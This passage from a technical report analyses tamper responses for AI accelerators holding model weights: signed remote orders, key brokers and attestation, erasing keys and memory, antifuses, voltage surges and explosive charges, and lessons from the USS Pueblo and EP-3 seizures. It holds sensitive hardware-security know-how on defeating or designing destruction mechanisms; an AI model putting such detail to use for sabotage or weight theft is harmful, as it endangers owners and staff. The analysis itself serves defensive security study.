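Sensors also help people who only want to do damage. Staat and colleagues argue that an attacker gains nothing by jamming their radio system, because jamming sets off the tamper response. That is true of a thief, but a saboteur might want to set off the response. The partners therefore still need guards during normal operation, even if the devices can protect their own secrets.

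An order from outside is more dangerous because its sender does not have to reach the building. In the three-party example, the agreement could require one, two or all three parties to sign the order. The table assumes that an attacker has a 1% chance each year of stealing any given party's key or forcing that party to sign. It also assumes that once a seizure begins, the host refuses to sign and each of the two partners has a 90% chance of signing in time.

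| Signatures required | Chance of a malicious order in a year | Chance of a valid order during a seizure |
|---|---|---|
| One | 3% | 99% |
| Two | 0.03% | 81% |
| Three | 0.0001% | None |

Requiring two signatures looks like the best compromise, but it would let the two partners together shut down an honest host's site, which the host might not accept. These figures are also based on the parties' risks being independent, but a crisis serious enough to cause a seizure could put pressure on all of them at once.

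The parties could set different requirements for different orders. For example, one partner might be able to pause the machines for a day, while erasing the keys would take two signatures. The parties could let only the sensors trigger permanent damage. Petrie and Aarne suggest a similar rule for updates to flexHEG devices, which would accept each type of update only if enough of the parties named in advance had approved it.

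An order to switch the sensors off for repairs needs just as much protection, since it would let someone open the device without triggering a response. Götte and Scheuermann propose a signed token that lets a trusted technician stop one specified module during a set period, if necessary in front of several independent witnesses.

Nvidia opposes remote shutdown altogether. In August 2025, some US policymakers were proposing hardware controls that could disable accelerators remotely. Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, argued against them in a post called *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* He wrote that such a control would be a permanent flaw that the owner could not remove and that hackers and hostile states would try to exploit. His main precedent was the Clipper chip, a 1990s US encryption chip with built-in government access, in which researchers found security flaws.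 He did not object to features such as remotely wiping a lost phone, because the user chooses and controls them.

Petrie and Aarne's design partly addresses this objection. They rule out secret means of surveillance or control, and want the guarantee processor's design and rules to be public so that outsiders can check them. Inspectors could compare randomly selected chips with the published design. A device could also contain guarantee processors from several manufacturers and act on a majority vote, although Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that this may make it easier for one compromised processor to sabotage the accelerator.

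Public rules would address the fear of a hidden switch, but not Nvidia's other concern that a single flaw in the checking code could let an attacker disable every chip that uses it. Owners would also have to trust whoever could change the rules, because Petrie and Aarne allow an update to alter the requirements for approving later updates.

For seized hardware, the partners could avoid much of this risk by leaving out the remote order, which stops working anyway once the host cuts the network. They would lose the chance to act in the last hour before the cut. With expiring licences, they could still stop the machines by refusing to renew, so a host that objects to kill switches may object to expiring licences too. But the host would know the expiry date in advance, and someone who stole a partner's signing key could not use it to cancel a licence already in force.

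## Erasing keys when hardware is seized

Zeroization, the rapid erasure of keys and other secrets, is the usual tamper response of a hardware security module. According to *Tamper Resistance*, the power for the key memory in the earliest modules ran through switches on the lid, so opening the lid erased the keys. The owner's staff had to reload them after a technician changed the batteries. An AI accelerator is harder to clear because its most valuable secret, the weights, can be billions of times larger than a key, and the chip needs them in readable form to compute.

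### From storage to the chip

The three-party data centre stores the weights encrypted with a 256-bit data key. Anyone with the files and this key can read the weights, so the partners have to decide where to keep the key.

They could keep it outside the building and send it to a machine only when a job starts. Nvidia's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes such an arrangement for commercial data centres:

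1. Software in a protected virtual machine on the server asks an outside service, the key broker, for the data key.
2. The server sends the broker signed reports from its processor or accelerators about their identity and condition.
3. A verification service compares the reports with known good values.
4. If they match, the broker sends the data key to the virtual machine over a secure channel.
5. The virtual machine uses the key to decrypt the model inside protected memory.

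Engineers call this check attestation, and the accelerator's own links also depend on it. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the chip releases its session keys, the temporary keys for encrypted traffic, only after attestation succeeds.

After a seizure, the partners would refuse all further requests. If the host switched a machine off to move it, the machine would lose its copy of the data key and could not get another. However, an honest host would also depend on the broker. If every interruption required a new key, a training run like Meta's, which was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, would need the broker eight or nine times a day.

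Alternatively, the partners could store the data key on site, encrypted with a device key that never leaves the chip. The machine could then restart without a network connection, but it could also do so after being seized. A host that extracted the device key could decrypt the weights without anyone else's approval.

The host must not have sole control of the broker. The partners could split the data key into parts and require several partners to cooperate, as banks did with the master keys of their security modules. Different departments were supposed to hold the parts, but Anderson found that managers often gave them all to the visiting engineer to save trouble.

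| Place | Secret | Usable there? |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | Weights | No, they are encrypted |
| Key broker | Data key | Yes, but outside the building if the partners run it |
| Links | Data key and weights in transit | No, if the link is encrypted |
| Server's main memory | Data key, and weights on their way to the accelerator | Yes, to software inside the virtual machine |
| Accelerator memory | Weights of the running model | Yes |
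| Accelerator die | Weights in use, session keys, device keys | Yes |

Main memory is an avoidable weak point. Anderson warns that hardware for guarding a key achieves little if it copies the key into main memory once the user has unlocked it. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* calls for data to arrive encrypted, be decrypted only inside the accelerator, and be encrypted again before the server can access it. According to the draft, Blackwell falls short of this because it relies on the server's processor to isolate the accelerator's memory.

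### Encrypted links and readable memory

Encryption makes erasure much easier, because destroying one key makes all the data encrypted with it unreadable. How much an accelerator has to overwrite therefore depends on what it encrypts. The table compares Nvidia's last three generations when the owner switches on confidential computing.

| Generation | Link to the processor | Links between accelerators | Contents of accelerator memory |
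|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Encrypted | Not encrypted | Readable |
| Blackwell | Encrypted | Encrypted | Sources disagree; assume readable |
| Rubin | Encrypted | Encrypted across the rack | Nvidia says "protected", which need not mean encrypted |

The link entries for Hopper and Blackwell come from *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, a white paper by Nvidia's Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025). All traffic in and out of a Blackwell chip uses 256-bit encryption, and the two ends of a link agree on a fresh key for each session. Once both ends destroy that key, an eavesdropper's recording of the session stays unreadable.

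Sources disagree about whether Blackwell's memory is encrypted. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the B100, an early Blackwell chip, introduced memory encryption, but the researchers could not yet rent one in confidential mode to test. *CloakLM* (2026), a proposal for obscuring how weights are laid out in memory, describes the weights on both Hopper and Blackwell as plain text behind an access control, which restricts which programs may read the memory but does not change the stored bits. Nvidia's white paper does not settle the question. It briefly mentions keys that encrypt and decrypt accelerator memory, but that passage also covers Hopper, and according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of Hopper's H100, code and data must be in plain text in that chip's memory while it runs. Until Nvidia clarifies this, the partners should assume that Blackwell's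 memory is readable.

Nvidia's current rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, extends confidential computing to 72 accelerators, 36 processors and the links between them, which Nvidia describes as a single security domain. VentureBeat reports that the rack encrypts every bus, and StorageReview specifies that the encryption applies to data in transit. A specification for seized hardware should address stored data separately.

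Full memory encryption would leave the weights readable only on the die, which holds just a small part of a large model at any moment. *CloakLM* considers the overhead prohibitive because the chip reads the weights on every pass through the model. Petrie and Aarne are more optimistic. They estimate the overhead at 11% of an H100's computing power and note that dedicated circuits can do most of the encryption work before the data arrives, so encryption need not add much delay. Neither view is based on tests of a chip that encrypts its memory this way.

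Nvidia now also sells Confidential Bare Metal, which lets a model's owner run the model on dedicated servers in someone else's data centre without trusting the operator. This is close to what the three partners want, but Nvidia's white paper still excludes sophisticated physical attacks from its scope.

### What to erase first

A 256-bit key takes up 32 bytes, so a circuit can overwrite every key on a chip in far less than a millisecond. The weights take longer, and the holder may cut the power before the circuit has finished. A sensible order therefore starts with the secrets that would survive a power cut:

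1. **Device keys.** A device keeps these while it is off, so that it can identify itself when it restarts. Without them, any data key stored on site becomes unreadable, and the holder cannot use the device's identity to request another key or sign a false status report.
2. **Working keys.** These include the data key itself and the keys for links and main memory. Erasing every copy makes the stored files and the encrypted part of main memory unreadable at once.
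3. **Weights in accelerator memory.** If the memory is not encrypted, the circuit has to overwrite it. The running job must stop first, or it could write readable data back into memory that the circuit has already cleared.
4. **Remnants on the die.** Small memories and registers still contain pieces of the weights and of recent work.

Encrypting main memory makes its contents much faster to destroy. A Vera processor can have up to 1.5 terabytes of main memory, about five times as much memory as a Rubin accelerator. Overwriting that at an assumed 1 terabyte a second would take 1.5 seconds. But if the processor encrypts its memory, as Intel's does for protected virtual machines, the circuit only needs to erase the key.

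Device keys can be hard to erase. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe an identity key that Nvidia fuses into each accelerator, and a circuit cannot clear fuses as it clears memory. Designers would have to add a way to destroy the key's pattern by blowing the remaining fuses, or keep the important keys in battery-powered erasable memory.

Current accelerators already have some of the functions needed to erase keys and data. Nvidia's temporary keys disappear when the owner shuts down the virtual machine or resets the accelerator. Resetting an H100 in confidential mode also scrubs its memory, so that the next customer can't read the previous customer's data. An enclosure's sensors could trigger the same functions. The partners would need to know how long the scrub takes, and whether it can finish on backup power without help from software that the host controls.

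### Overwriting 192 gigabytes

An accelerator with 192 gigabytes of memory holds 6 billion times as much data as a 256-bit key. The minimum time to overwrite it is

time = memory size ÷ memory bandwidth

At 8 terabytes a second, this gives 192 ÷ 8,000 = 0.024 seconds, or 24 milliseconds. The table compares this with two newer accelerators. Rubin's figures come from Nvidia's specifications. Blackwell Ultra's memory size comes from Supermicro's *Secure AI* and its bandwidth from VentureBeat.

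| Accelerator | Memory | Bandwidth | Time to overwrite once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell | 192 GB | 8 TB/s | 24 ms |
| Blackwell Ultra | 288 GB | 8 TB/s | 36 ms |
| Rubin | 288 GB | 19.2 TB/s | 15 ms |

Nvidia originally announced a memory bandwidth of about 22 terabytes a second for Rubin, which would have meant 13 milliseconds. SemiAnalysis expected the first chips to be slower because memory suppliers were struggling to meet the target.

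A full rack takes no longer than one accelerator, because each chip clears its own memory. These times assume peak bandwidth, but even at half speed all three accelerators would finish in under a tenth of a second. The radio system described earlier would need 2.5 to 7 seconds just to detect tampering with the server.

The overwriting needs power throughout. If a B200 drew its full 1,200 watts for 24 milliseconds, it would use

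1,200 × 0.024 ≈ 29 joules

At full power, clearing the memory of 72 accelerators would take about 2,100 joules, less than 1% of the energy in a large laptop battery. Supplying that energy fast enough is harder, because the backup source would have to deliver 86 kilowatts for an instant. Clearing memory probably takes less than full power, since most of the arithmetic circuits could be idle. Even so, an accelerator needs a much more powerful backup source than a security module that only erases keys.

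If the power fails after 12 milliseconds, half of the 192 gigabytes is still there. A model with some damaged weights may still work, and further training might repair it, whereas a key with a single wrong bit is useless until someone corrects it. The circuit could therefore overwrite part of every layer first, so that an interrupted erasure doesn't leave the last layers intact.

### Contents that outlast the power

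Whatever the circuit has not overwritten when the power fails must fade on its own. This takes time because of data remanence, the persistence of memory contents after erasure or loss of power. Anderson reports several kinds:

- Ordinary working memory (DRAM, the type used in accelerators) can keep its contents for several seconds without power, and for longer when cold.
- Static memory, which security modules use for keys, can become permanently marked by data it has held for years. In one module, about 90% of the relevant bits returned to their old values at the next start, which was enough to recover the keys.
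- Flash memory, which keeps data without power, can still contain recoverable data after several erasures.

Several seconds is more than a hundred times longer than the 24 milliseconds needed to overwrite the memory. Cutting the power is therefore a poor substitute for overwriting, though better than leaving a machine running with the weights loaded. Accelerator memory is difficult to remove in those seconds because the manufacturer bonds it into the same package as the die.

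To guard against remanence, security modules keep their keys in a small memory that the tamper circuit can clear completely. The better ones also have temperature and radiation alarms, because cold and radiation can both preserve memory contents. To prevent permanent marks, a module can also regularly move or invert its stored keys so that no cell holds the same value for years.

A temperature alarm that erases a module when it freezes may go off during delivery, because aircraft holds can get as cold as −40 °C. Some modules that Anderson's group bought online had already erased themselves when they arrived.

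Designers also can't rely on a single test, because remanence varies unpredictably within a product line and seems to have increased as memory cells have shrunk. A device might pass with one batch of chips and fail with chips of the same make bought a year later. The partners should ask for tests on samples from each batch of accelerators, after long use and at the lowest temperature the alarm allows. If one pass of overwriting left traces, three passes would take only 72 milliseconds.

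### Erasing a key the chip needs to start

Erasing the keys discussed so far protects the weights but does not stop the accelerator from running something else. O'Gara and colleagues suggest also deleting a key that the chip needs to start, as some commercial security modules already do. The manufacturer would encrypt the accelerator's firmware, and the chip would decrypt it with its own key each time it powered up. Without the key, the chip could not load the firmware. A running chip has already loaded its firmware, so the tamper circuit would also have to reset it.

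Petrie and Aarne's objection to locking firmware with a PUF key also applies here. One leaked copy of the firmware could revive every device, even if each chip has a different key, because the keys all protect the same firmware. The copy would also still carry the manufacturer's signature, so a signature check alone would not reject it.

The erased information could be different for every device, so that settings leaked from one accelerator would be no use in another. Petrie and Aarne mention tuned coefficients, which adjust a chip for its own small manufacturing differences. O'Gara and colleagues similarly suggest deleting calibration constants that the chip's connections need. Erasing such settings works only if the chip cannot measure them again by itself when it starts.

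The manufacturer's tuning procedure could still leak, but the holder would then have to repeat it for every chip. If this took one hour per chip and the host had 20 test benches, the host could restore 10,000 accelerators in 500 hours, or about 21 days. Tuning would have to take nearly three hours per chip to occupy the host for the 60 days that the partners need. A leaked copy of the firmware might revive all 10,000 with little work on each.

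The manufacturer should not keep a central list of the constants, because a rogue employee could leak that too. But if nobody has a copy, every false alarm could permanently disable one of the owner's accelerators. The partners could keep the list in encrypted form and require joint approval to restore a device.

O'Gara and colleagues also propose pairing components, so that each part checks the identity of the others and will not work with a replacement. The holder then could not simply swap an erased part for an intact one from another machine.

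### What the host still has

If the erasure covers only the keys and weights, the host keeps 10,000 working accelerators, which would cost $300 million to replace at $30,000 each. It also keeps the encrypted files. It could not find the data key by trying all 2²⁵⁶ possibilities, but if a copy of the key turned up years later, it could open them. The partners can re-encrypt their own copies with a new key, but not the host's.

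Erasure also doesn't affect copies elsewhere. The host may have copied the weights before the seizure, or erasure may have failed on one machine in the building. The partners will want a backup of the model and its key so that a false alarm doesn't destroy their work, but a thief could steal the model from the backup instead. They should keep the backup outside the host's territory and divide the key among several people who will not give all the parts to one engineer.

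The host can meanwhile load its own model, or one with public weights, and the seized accelerators will run it as fast as before.

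## Disabling or destroying the accelerator

Erasing the keys still leaves the host in the three-party example with 10,000 working accelerators, which it can use to train its own model. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips in 56 days. If training sped up in proportion to the number of chips, 10,000 similar accelerators would do the same work in under 12 days. Partners who fear this need a tamper response that also disables the accelerators.

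For promises about future use, Petrie and Aarne want tampering to disable the accelerator permanently. An expired licence already stops a chip that nobody has tampered with. Permanent disabling protects the licence check, because a host that tries to remove it makes the chip permanently unusable instead of just locked.

A party that wants to deny computing power can tolerate some failures. The table shows how long a V3-sized training run would take on the accelerators the host unlocked.

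| Share of 10,000 disabled | Accelerators left | Time to train |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 23 days |
| 80% | 2,000 | 57 days |
| 90% | 1,000 | 115 days |
| 99% | 100 | About 3 years |

If the partners need 60 days to respond, the mechanism has to disable about 81% of the chips. The host could still run a finished model, which might need only 20 chips.

### From a locked chip to a broken one

The options below run from the most reversible to the least.

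| Option | Can it be added to existing chips? | What could the host repair? | Energy kept in reserve | Testing so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing to start | Yes, through firmware | Everything, if it defeats the check | None | Many commercial chips already check their firmware |
| Losing calibration data | Probably not | Everything, with a copy of the data or the tuning procedure | Enough to erase a small memory | A proposal |
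| Antifuses | No | Very little, if they are spread across the chip | A high-voltage supply | Chips use antifuses for storage; mass disabling is a proposal |
| Excess voltage | Yes | Parts around the die, but not a broken die | Charged capacitors | One small circuit has destroyed itself |
| Heat or force | In principle | Nothing on a shattered die | A small electrical pulse, plus stored chemical energy in some designs | Laboratory chips, and Nvidia P100s outside a working server |

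Secure Boot already prevents a chip from starting when its firmware is not authentic. O'Gara and colleagues describe milder restrictions for chips without a valid licence, which could slow the whole chip or limit a single function, such as memory transfers. Petrie first proposed a firmware lock as the fastest option to implement, since it uses security hardware that chips already have. The later design in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* uses thousands of security blocks because a physical attack on a single point could defeat such a lock.

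A lock also gives the partners something to bargain with, since they can offer to restart $300 million worth of accelerators if the host withdraws its troops. But the host then has a reason to threaten or bribe whoever can issue the licences. Permanently disabling the chips removes that reason because nobody can restart them.

**Losing calibration data.** A chip that lost the calibration constants for its connections couldn't exchange data reliably, although its silicon would be undamaged. Erasing the constants takes little energy, or none if they are stored in memory that loses its contents when the power is cut. The host may be able to repeat the calibration, so losing the constants is more a delay than destruction. The manufacturer would probably have to design a new chip that depends on them.

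**Antifuses.** An antifuse works in the opposite way to an ordinary fuse. It starts disconnected, and a high voltage connects it permanently. *Defense-in-Depth* (2019), a paper on protecting chip designs, describes an antifuse as a standard transistor that has high resistance until someone programs it, and notes that antifuses can be made small enough for 7-nanometre chips. Manufacturers use them to store keys and other data that should never change.

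Petrie and Aarne propose scattering thousands or millions of small components through an accelerator that works only if they are in a particular state. Tampering would set many of them at once, disabling the accelerator. Petrie and colleagues mention a similar option that blows a large number of microscopic fuses. The host could not reset the components or the fuses, so to restore the accelerator it would have to alter the circuit around each one.

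The high-voltage supply is a weak point. Petrie, discussing a different use of antifuses, notes that an attacker may be able to disable an external supply. The supply and its backup power should therefore be inside the enclosure. Writing speed matters too. At an assumed 50 microseconds each, setting a million antifuses in sequence would take 50 seconds, but setting the 1,000 most damaging ones first would take 0.05 seconds.

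Antifuses would also take years to deploy. Petrie and Aarne estimate that changes to the chip itself would take one to four years to reach all leading designs. Including the time for older chips to lose their value at the frontier, the total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from when manufacturers start work.

**Excess voltage.** Petrie and Aarne describe capacitors that charge during normal operation and discharge into critical parts of the chip when a sensor detects tampering. This needs no change to the die, so they consider it a good option for existing accelerators.

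The closest test, reported in *Self-Destructing Circuits and More Security Schemes* (Moore, 2024), involved a circuit much smaller than an accelerator, built by a University of Vermont team with the chip company Marvell. The circuit generates a key from manufacturing irregularities, as other PUFs do, and can destroy itself by applying 2.5 volts to transistors that normally run on less than 1. The extra current pushes metal atoms out of place in the narrowest wires until the wires break, while the voltage punctures the thin insulation inside the transistors and causes short circuits.

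The team wants to use it in products. According to the Vermont newspaper Seven Days, the chip could destroy itself if someone tampered with the metal case around it, or when a recycler entered a code. But the experiment destroyed only the circuit that generated the key. An accelerator has tens of billions of transistors and a power system built to keep its voltage steady. If a surge burned out the power components but spared the die, the host would only need to repair the board. Engineers would have to test how much of the die still worked after a surge, and whether the memory beside it survived.

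The last option is to break the silicon with heat or force. Pandey and Mastrangelo (2022), in *Towards Transient Electronics through Heat Triggered Shattering of Off-the-Shelf Electronic Chips*, altered ordinary chips in advance so that they shattered completely when heated. A 2025 proof of concept, *Stretchable and Biodegradable Thermally Expandable Composites with Microfluidics*, used heat to break small arrays of transistors. Neither team worked with AI accelerators. A heat-triggered design in an accelerator would have to tolerate years of running hot under a powerful cooler and still work when needed. Petrie and Aarne call destruction by heat the more experimental of their options.

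### The test on Nvidia P100s

In August 2025, a speaker at the security conference BSides Las Vegas reported setting off explosive charges against Nvidia P100s, which are older data-centre accelerators. The conference's page for the talk, *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (2025), lists eight set-ups.

| Result | Number of set-ups |
|---|---|
| Die destroyed | 4 |
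| Chip knocked loose | 1 |
| Chip intact, or no destruction | 2 |
| Result unclear or ineffective | 1 |

The author nevertheless describes the charges as "capable of reliably destroying critical GPU components" and the approach as "suitable for immediate deployment". The table supports a weaker claim, because only six of the set-ups used the kind of commercial charge the author recommends, and two of those destroyed the die. The other two set-ups that destroyed it used different explosives.

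The eight trials tested different arrangements to find one that worked, so four out of eight is not a failure rate for a finished product. The claim of reliability applies to a correctly installed charge, and the recommended arrangement did destroy the die, but the table lists only one trial of it. With 95% confidence, one success in one trial shows only that the true success rate is at least 5%. The partners in the training example need the arrangement to work at least 81% of the time. Showing that with the same confidence would take 15 successes in a row, and showing a rate of at least 95% would take 59.

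The paper also cites the charges' long record in harsh industrial conditions. That record is good evidence that they go off when triggered, but little evidence that they break an accelerator, and in the failed set-ups the accelerator survived.

The test covered only the last step of a tamper response. It included no tamper sensor, and the accelerators were not in a running server. The author leaves the connection to tamper detection for future work. Suppose a sensor notices 95% of intrusions, the firing circuit works 98% of the time and the charge breaks the die 95% of the time. The whole system then succeeds

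0.95 × 0.98 × 0.95 ≈ 88%

of the time, even though every part looks reliable. In a running server, the designers would also have to account for heat, vibration, coolant and the machines next door.

Most of the results describe the chip and do not separately report the condition of its memory. If the aim is to protect the weights, the memory matters at least as much, so a charge could be used in addition to overwriting the memory, but not instead of it.

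### What a destructive device costs its owner

The P100 tests took place at suitable facilities, with government permits and licensed staff. A data centre would have to meet similar obligations for years. The BSides author lists permits for storage and handling, safety rules for installation and maintenance, staff training, containment that protects people even during deliberate tampering, and a disposal procedure. The rules differ between jurisdictions, so the three partners might have to satisfy the law in each country where they build, ship or install the devices.

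**Accidents.** False alarms are much more serious when the response is an explosion. In the earlier example, a site with 100,000 accelerators had 100 false alarms a year, which was acceptable when each one meant losing only a chip. With explosive charges, the same rate would mean about two unplanned explosions a week in a building where people work.

To reduce accidents to one in ten years across 100,000 devices, each device could average no more than one false alarm in a million years. Showing that with 95% confidence would take about 3 million device-years of testing without a false alarm, or 30 years of running all 100,000 devices. Designers would have to rely instead on tests of individual parts and on safety mechanisms that must all fail at once to cause an accident.

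**Fire and chain reactions.** Heat or fragments from one device could damage cables, coolant pipes and backup batteries, or start a fire. The shock might also trip the tamper sensors of neighbouring devices. If each destroyed device sets off an average of r others, one false alarm destroys an average of

1 ÷ (1 − r)

devices, as long as r is less than 1. At r = 0.5, the owner loses two. At r = 0.9, the owner loses ten, and if r reaches 1, the reaction could spread through the whole rack. Containment therefore has to protect the neighbouring machines as well as the staff.

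**Repair.** At the failure rate assumed earlier, the same site would have 5,000 broken devices a year that still contained a live explosive charge. Ordinary technicians could not safely open them or send them back to the manufacturer. Large capacitors used for electronic disabling can also give a dangerous shock, but technicians would not have to handle explosives during routine repairs.

**Transport and insurance.** The author says the completed assemblies would need testing against shipping regulations, as well as permits and classifications. The goal is a sealed, certified unit that people could handle and ship without a licence. The author expects any design safe enough for a normal computer room to pass the transport tests. A device has to be armed in transit to guard against tampering in the supply chain, but carriers would presumably prefer it disarmed. Insurers would have little experience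 to help them estimate losses, and might refuse cover or charge heavily for it.

After a seizure, the host's soldiers and engineers would be the people nearest to the devices. If a charge injured one of them, the host could accuse its partners of planting booby traps. Clear warnings and strong containment would make the accusation less convincing, but the partners should settle in the original agreement who is liable for such injuries.

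### Physical destruction or electronic disabling

Supporters of physical destruction argue that it leaves nothing to analyse. The BSides author points out that an adversary with enough time can image a chip, learn its design and extract its secrets, and concludes that destruction gives stronger guarantees than zeroization. *Physical Design Obfuscation of Hardware* (2019) partly supports this conclusion. It describes an IBM security module that can wipe its data and burn fuses when its enclosure detects tampering. Wiping and fuse-burning can protect the keys, but an attacker can still study the circuit.

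The same paper also identifies the argument's main weakness, which is that attackers often have more than one chip. A host with 10,000 identical accelerators could sacrifice 100 to learn how the protection works and still have 99% left. It might also own the same model elsewhere. Shattering one die does not hide a design that exists in thousands of copies, so destruction mainly protects what is unique to that device, such as its keys and any remnants of the weights. If the device has already erased those, breaking the die guards against a failed erasure and makes repair impossible. Antifuses spread through the chip could also make repair nearly impossible, without endangering anyone.

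Electronic disabling may also be easier for a host state to accept, though recent experience is discouraging. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a report that China's cyber regulator had called a meeting with Nvidia over "serious security issues" with its chips, including an alleged ability to shut them down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had kill switches and compared such a control to a car dealership keeping a remote for the customer's parking brake. Both objections are to a control that somebody else can operate, possibly in secret. A host might be more willing to accept a published mechanism that only a sensor inside the enclosure can trigger, because its partners could not use it against an honest host.

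Even milder measures, such as tracking chips, can be contested. In March 2026, the US Semiconductor Industry Association called proposed location requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could implement the requirements. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that cloud providers outside the US that rent out its data-centre accelerators must use its software to verify where the chips are, as reported in TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers*. A manufacturer can thus impose a check on foreign customers quickly once it decides to, but verifying a chip's location is a much smaller demand than letting the chip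 destroy itself.

For the three partners, electronic disabling is the better choice for most of the accelerators in the building. Expiring licences could lock the existing accelerators, and capacitors could back up the lock once tests on complete accelerators had shown that a surge destroys the die. Later generations could use antifuses instead. Physical destruction makes more sense for the handful of devices that hold the key to the weights. If there were ten such devices, and each had one false alarm in 1,000 years, a false alarm would destroy one of them about once a century. Ten devices are also few enough for the partners to put each one in a strong container away from staff and other machines.

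## What emergency destruction achieved in real seizures

No state is known to have seized accelerators that could erase their own secrets. The closest evidence comes from two captures of US intelligence equipment that the crews tried to destroy by hand. In two other cases, involving nuclear weapons and chipmaking machines, the owners reportedly prepared for a seizure that has not happened.

| Case | Warning | What the owner wanted to deny the captor | What survived | What others did next |
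|---|---|---|---|---|
| USS Pueblo, 1968 | 20–40 minutes of destruction before the boarding | Cipher machines, keys, papers, intercept equipment | Most papers and nearly all the intercept equipment | Stopped using the captured keys the next day |
| EP-3 aircraft, 2001 | 29 minutes before landing, about 26 after | The same, plus software | The most sensitive software | Replaced all keys but one within 15 hours |
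| US nuclear weapons with coded locks | No known capture | A usable weapon | Untested | The aim is to recover the weapon |
| ASML machines in Taiwan | No invasion so far | Advanced chip production | Untested | Reported plans only |

### USS Pueblo

On 23 January 1968, North Korean forces captured the USS Pueblo, a US Navy ship that was intercepting radio and radar signals off North Korea, and held its crew for eleven months. The National Security Agency (NSA), which protects US government communications and intercepts foreign ones, then used the crew's accounts to work out what North Korea had gained.

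According to NSA's *Cryptologic/Cryptographic Damage Assessment*, the crew was ordered fairly early to prepare to destroy classified material, but did not start until the North Koreans opened fire. They burned papers in two or three bins. They packed others into weighted bags, then laundry bags and mattress covers, but threw only one bag overboard. NSA estimated that North Korea got between 50% and 80% of the classified documents. The range is wide because nobody knew how much torn paper the North Koreans could piece together.

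The intercept equipment survived even better. The crew had a few axes and sledgehammers and little room to use them. They smashed the front panels, which jammed the units in their racks and blocked access to the parts inside. They damaged only about 5% of the equipment beyond repair, and NSA thought even that probably made little difference, because North Korea had also captured spare parts and maintenance manuals. Station HYPO's *The Cost of Capture* (2025) quotes an NSA historian who called the seizure "everyone's worst nightmare".

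The ship also carried ten cipher machines. Crypto Museum reports that the crew properly destroyed only one of the two KW-7s, which encrypted teletype messages. Yet NSA rated the threat to US communications from losing the machines as "zero to minimal". Operators set up each machine with a key from a printed list or punched card, and changed the key at least once a day. NSA's *Possible Damage Resulting from Compromise of Technical or Personnel of the Pueblo* explains that only a machine with the identical key could read a message.

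On 24 January, the day after the capture, users of the main systems received orders to stop using the captured keys. According to the NSA, the US had by 1 March replaced all the reserve keys, which were meant for later months.

New keys protected only later messages. The ship still had the keys for November and December 1967, and anyone who had recorded messages encrypted with them could now read those messages. NSA thought the Soviet Union probably had such recordings. Navy rules required the crew to destroy each month's keys by the 15th of the following month, so both sets should have been gone at least eight days before the capture. In January 1968 officials assumed the crew had followed the rule, and nobody reviewed the old messages for what they might reveal.

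Four of the ten machines had no operational use on the voyage because their keys were ashore. NSA called the capture of excess equipment and materials the most significant cryptographic loss.

### The keys John Walker sold

NSA's low rating for the lost machines depended on the captor having no other source of keys, but John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, sold keys to the Soviet Union for years before his arrest in 1985. We Are The Mighty's *The real reason North Korea's capture of the USS Pueblo* concludes that Walker's keys and the captured equipment together gave the Communist states everything they needed to read US messages.

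That conclusion is partly an inference, although North Korea's capture of the machines and Walker's sale of the keys are both documented. In its assessment, NSA found no firm evidence that North Korea had passed what it captured to another Communist government, but considered this reasonable to assume. The inference is plausible, but it does not show which messages the Soviet Union read or how much the Pueblo's machines helped.

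Even so, the case shows that replacing keys, the usual response to a seizure, does little good if a spy leaks the new ones too. In the three-party example, a host planning a seizure might already have an agent among the people who run the partners' key broker. The partners should therefore check who has access to the replacement keys before relying on them.

### The EP-3 landing on Hainan

On 1 April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with a US Navy EP-3E surveillance aircraft over the South China Sea. The EP-3E's pilot recovered from a steep dive and landed at a military airfield on the Chinese island of Hainan, where China detained the 24 crew members for 11 days. The US Navy and NSA assessed the damage in a classified report that July. The Intercept's *Snowden Documents Reveal Scope of Secrets Exposed to China in 2001* (2017) made the report public.

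The aircraft landed 29 minutes after the collision, and the crew got off about 26 minutes later. They spent the first several minutes preparing to bail out, and after landing they did little more than tear up papers and tapes. The investigators nevertheless concluded that the crew had enough time to throw every sensitive item out of the aircraft.

| Material | What the crew did | Result |
|---|---|---|
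| 16 cipher devices | Erased the keys | China got the devices without keys |
| Paper keys and codebooks | Threw out about 95%, tore up the rest | China kept some of the torn pieces |
| Three laptops for analysing radar signals | Hit them with an axe, threw two out | One stayed aboard, probably with a readable drive |
| Computer for decoding weapons-system signals | Threw it on the deck | Investigators assumed China got all the data |
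| Laptop with signal-analysis software | Stowed it undamaged | Investigators assumed China got all the data |
| Installed radar-intercept equipment | Erased settings, smashed displays and controls | Key tuners and processors survived |

When the investigators re-enacted the attempt to destroy the signal-decoding computer, its hard drive was not damaged. China later returned that computer and the signal-analysis laptop with shattered drives. The investigators believed Chinese technicians had copied the drives and then broken them.

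Only one of the 24 crew members had taken part in an in-flight destruction drill, and eight had received no training in it. The aircraft carried no shredder, and its axe was a dull hatchet about 16 inches long. The crew used a metal box full of keys as a hammer until it burst open, then lost time gathering the contents.

Some of the crew were preparing for a landing in the sea, which the pilot had first told them to expect. Their squadron's plan allowed secret material to sink with the aircraft if the water was more than 6,000 feet deep, so they packed papers into a cabinet and put the signal-analysis laptop in the galley. The pilot then decided to land on Hainan, but many of the crew did not know until they saw land or heard the wheels come down.

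The destruction also cut off the crew's own communications. The crew removed power from a satellite radio, which erased its frequencies, and regained contact only because an officer remembered one of them after landing. The investigators recommended telling crews which equipment to destroy last. In a data centre, that would include the equipment that carries the partners' orders and status signals.

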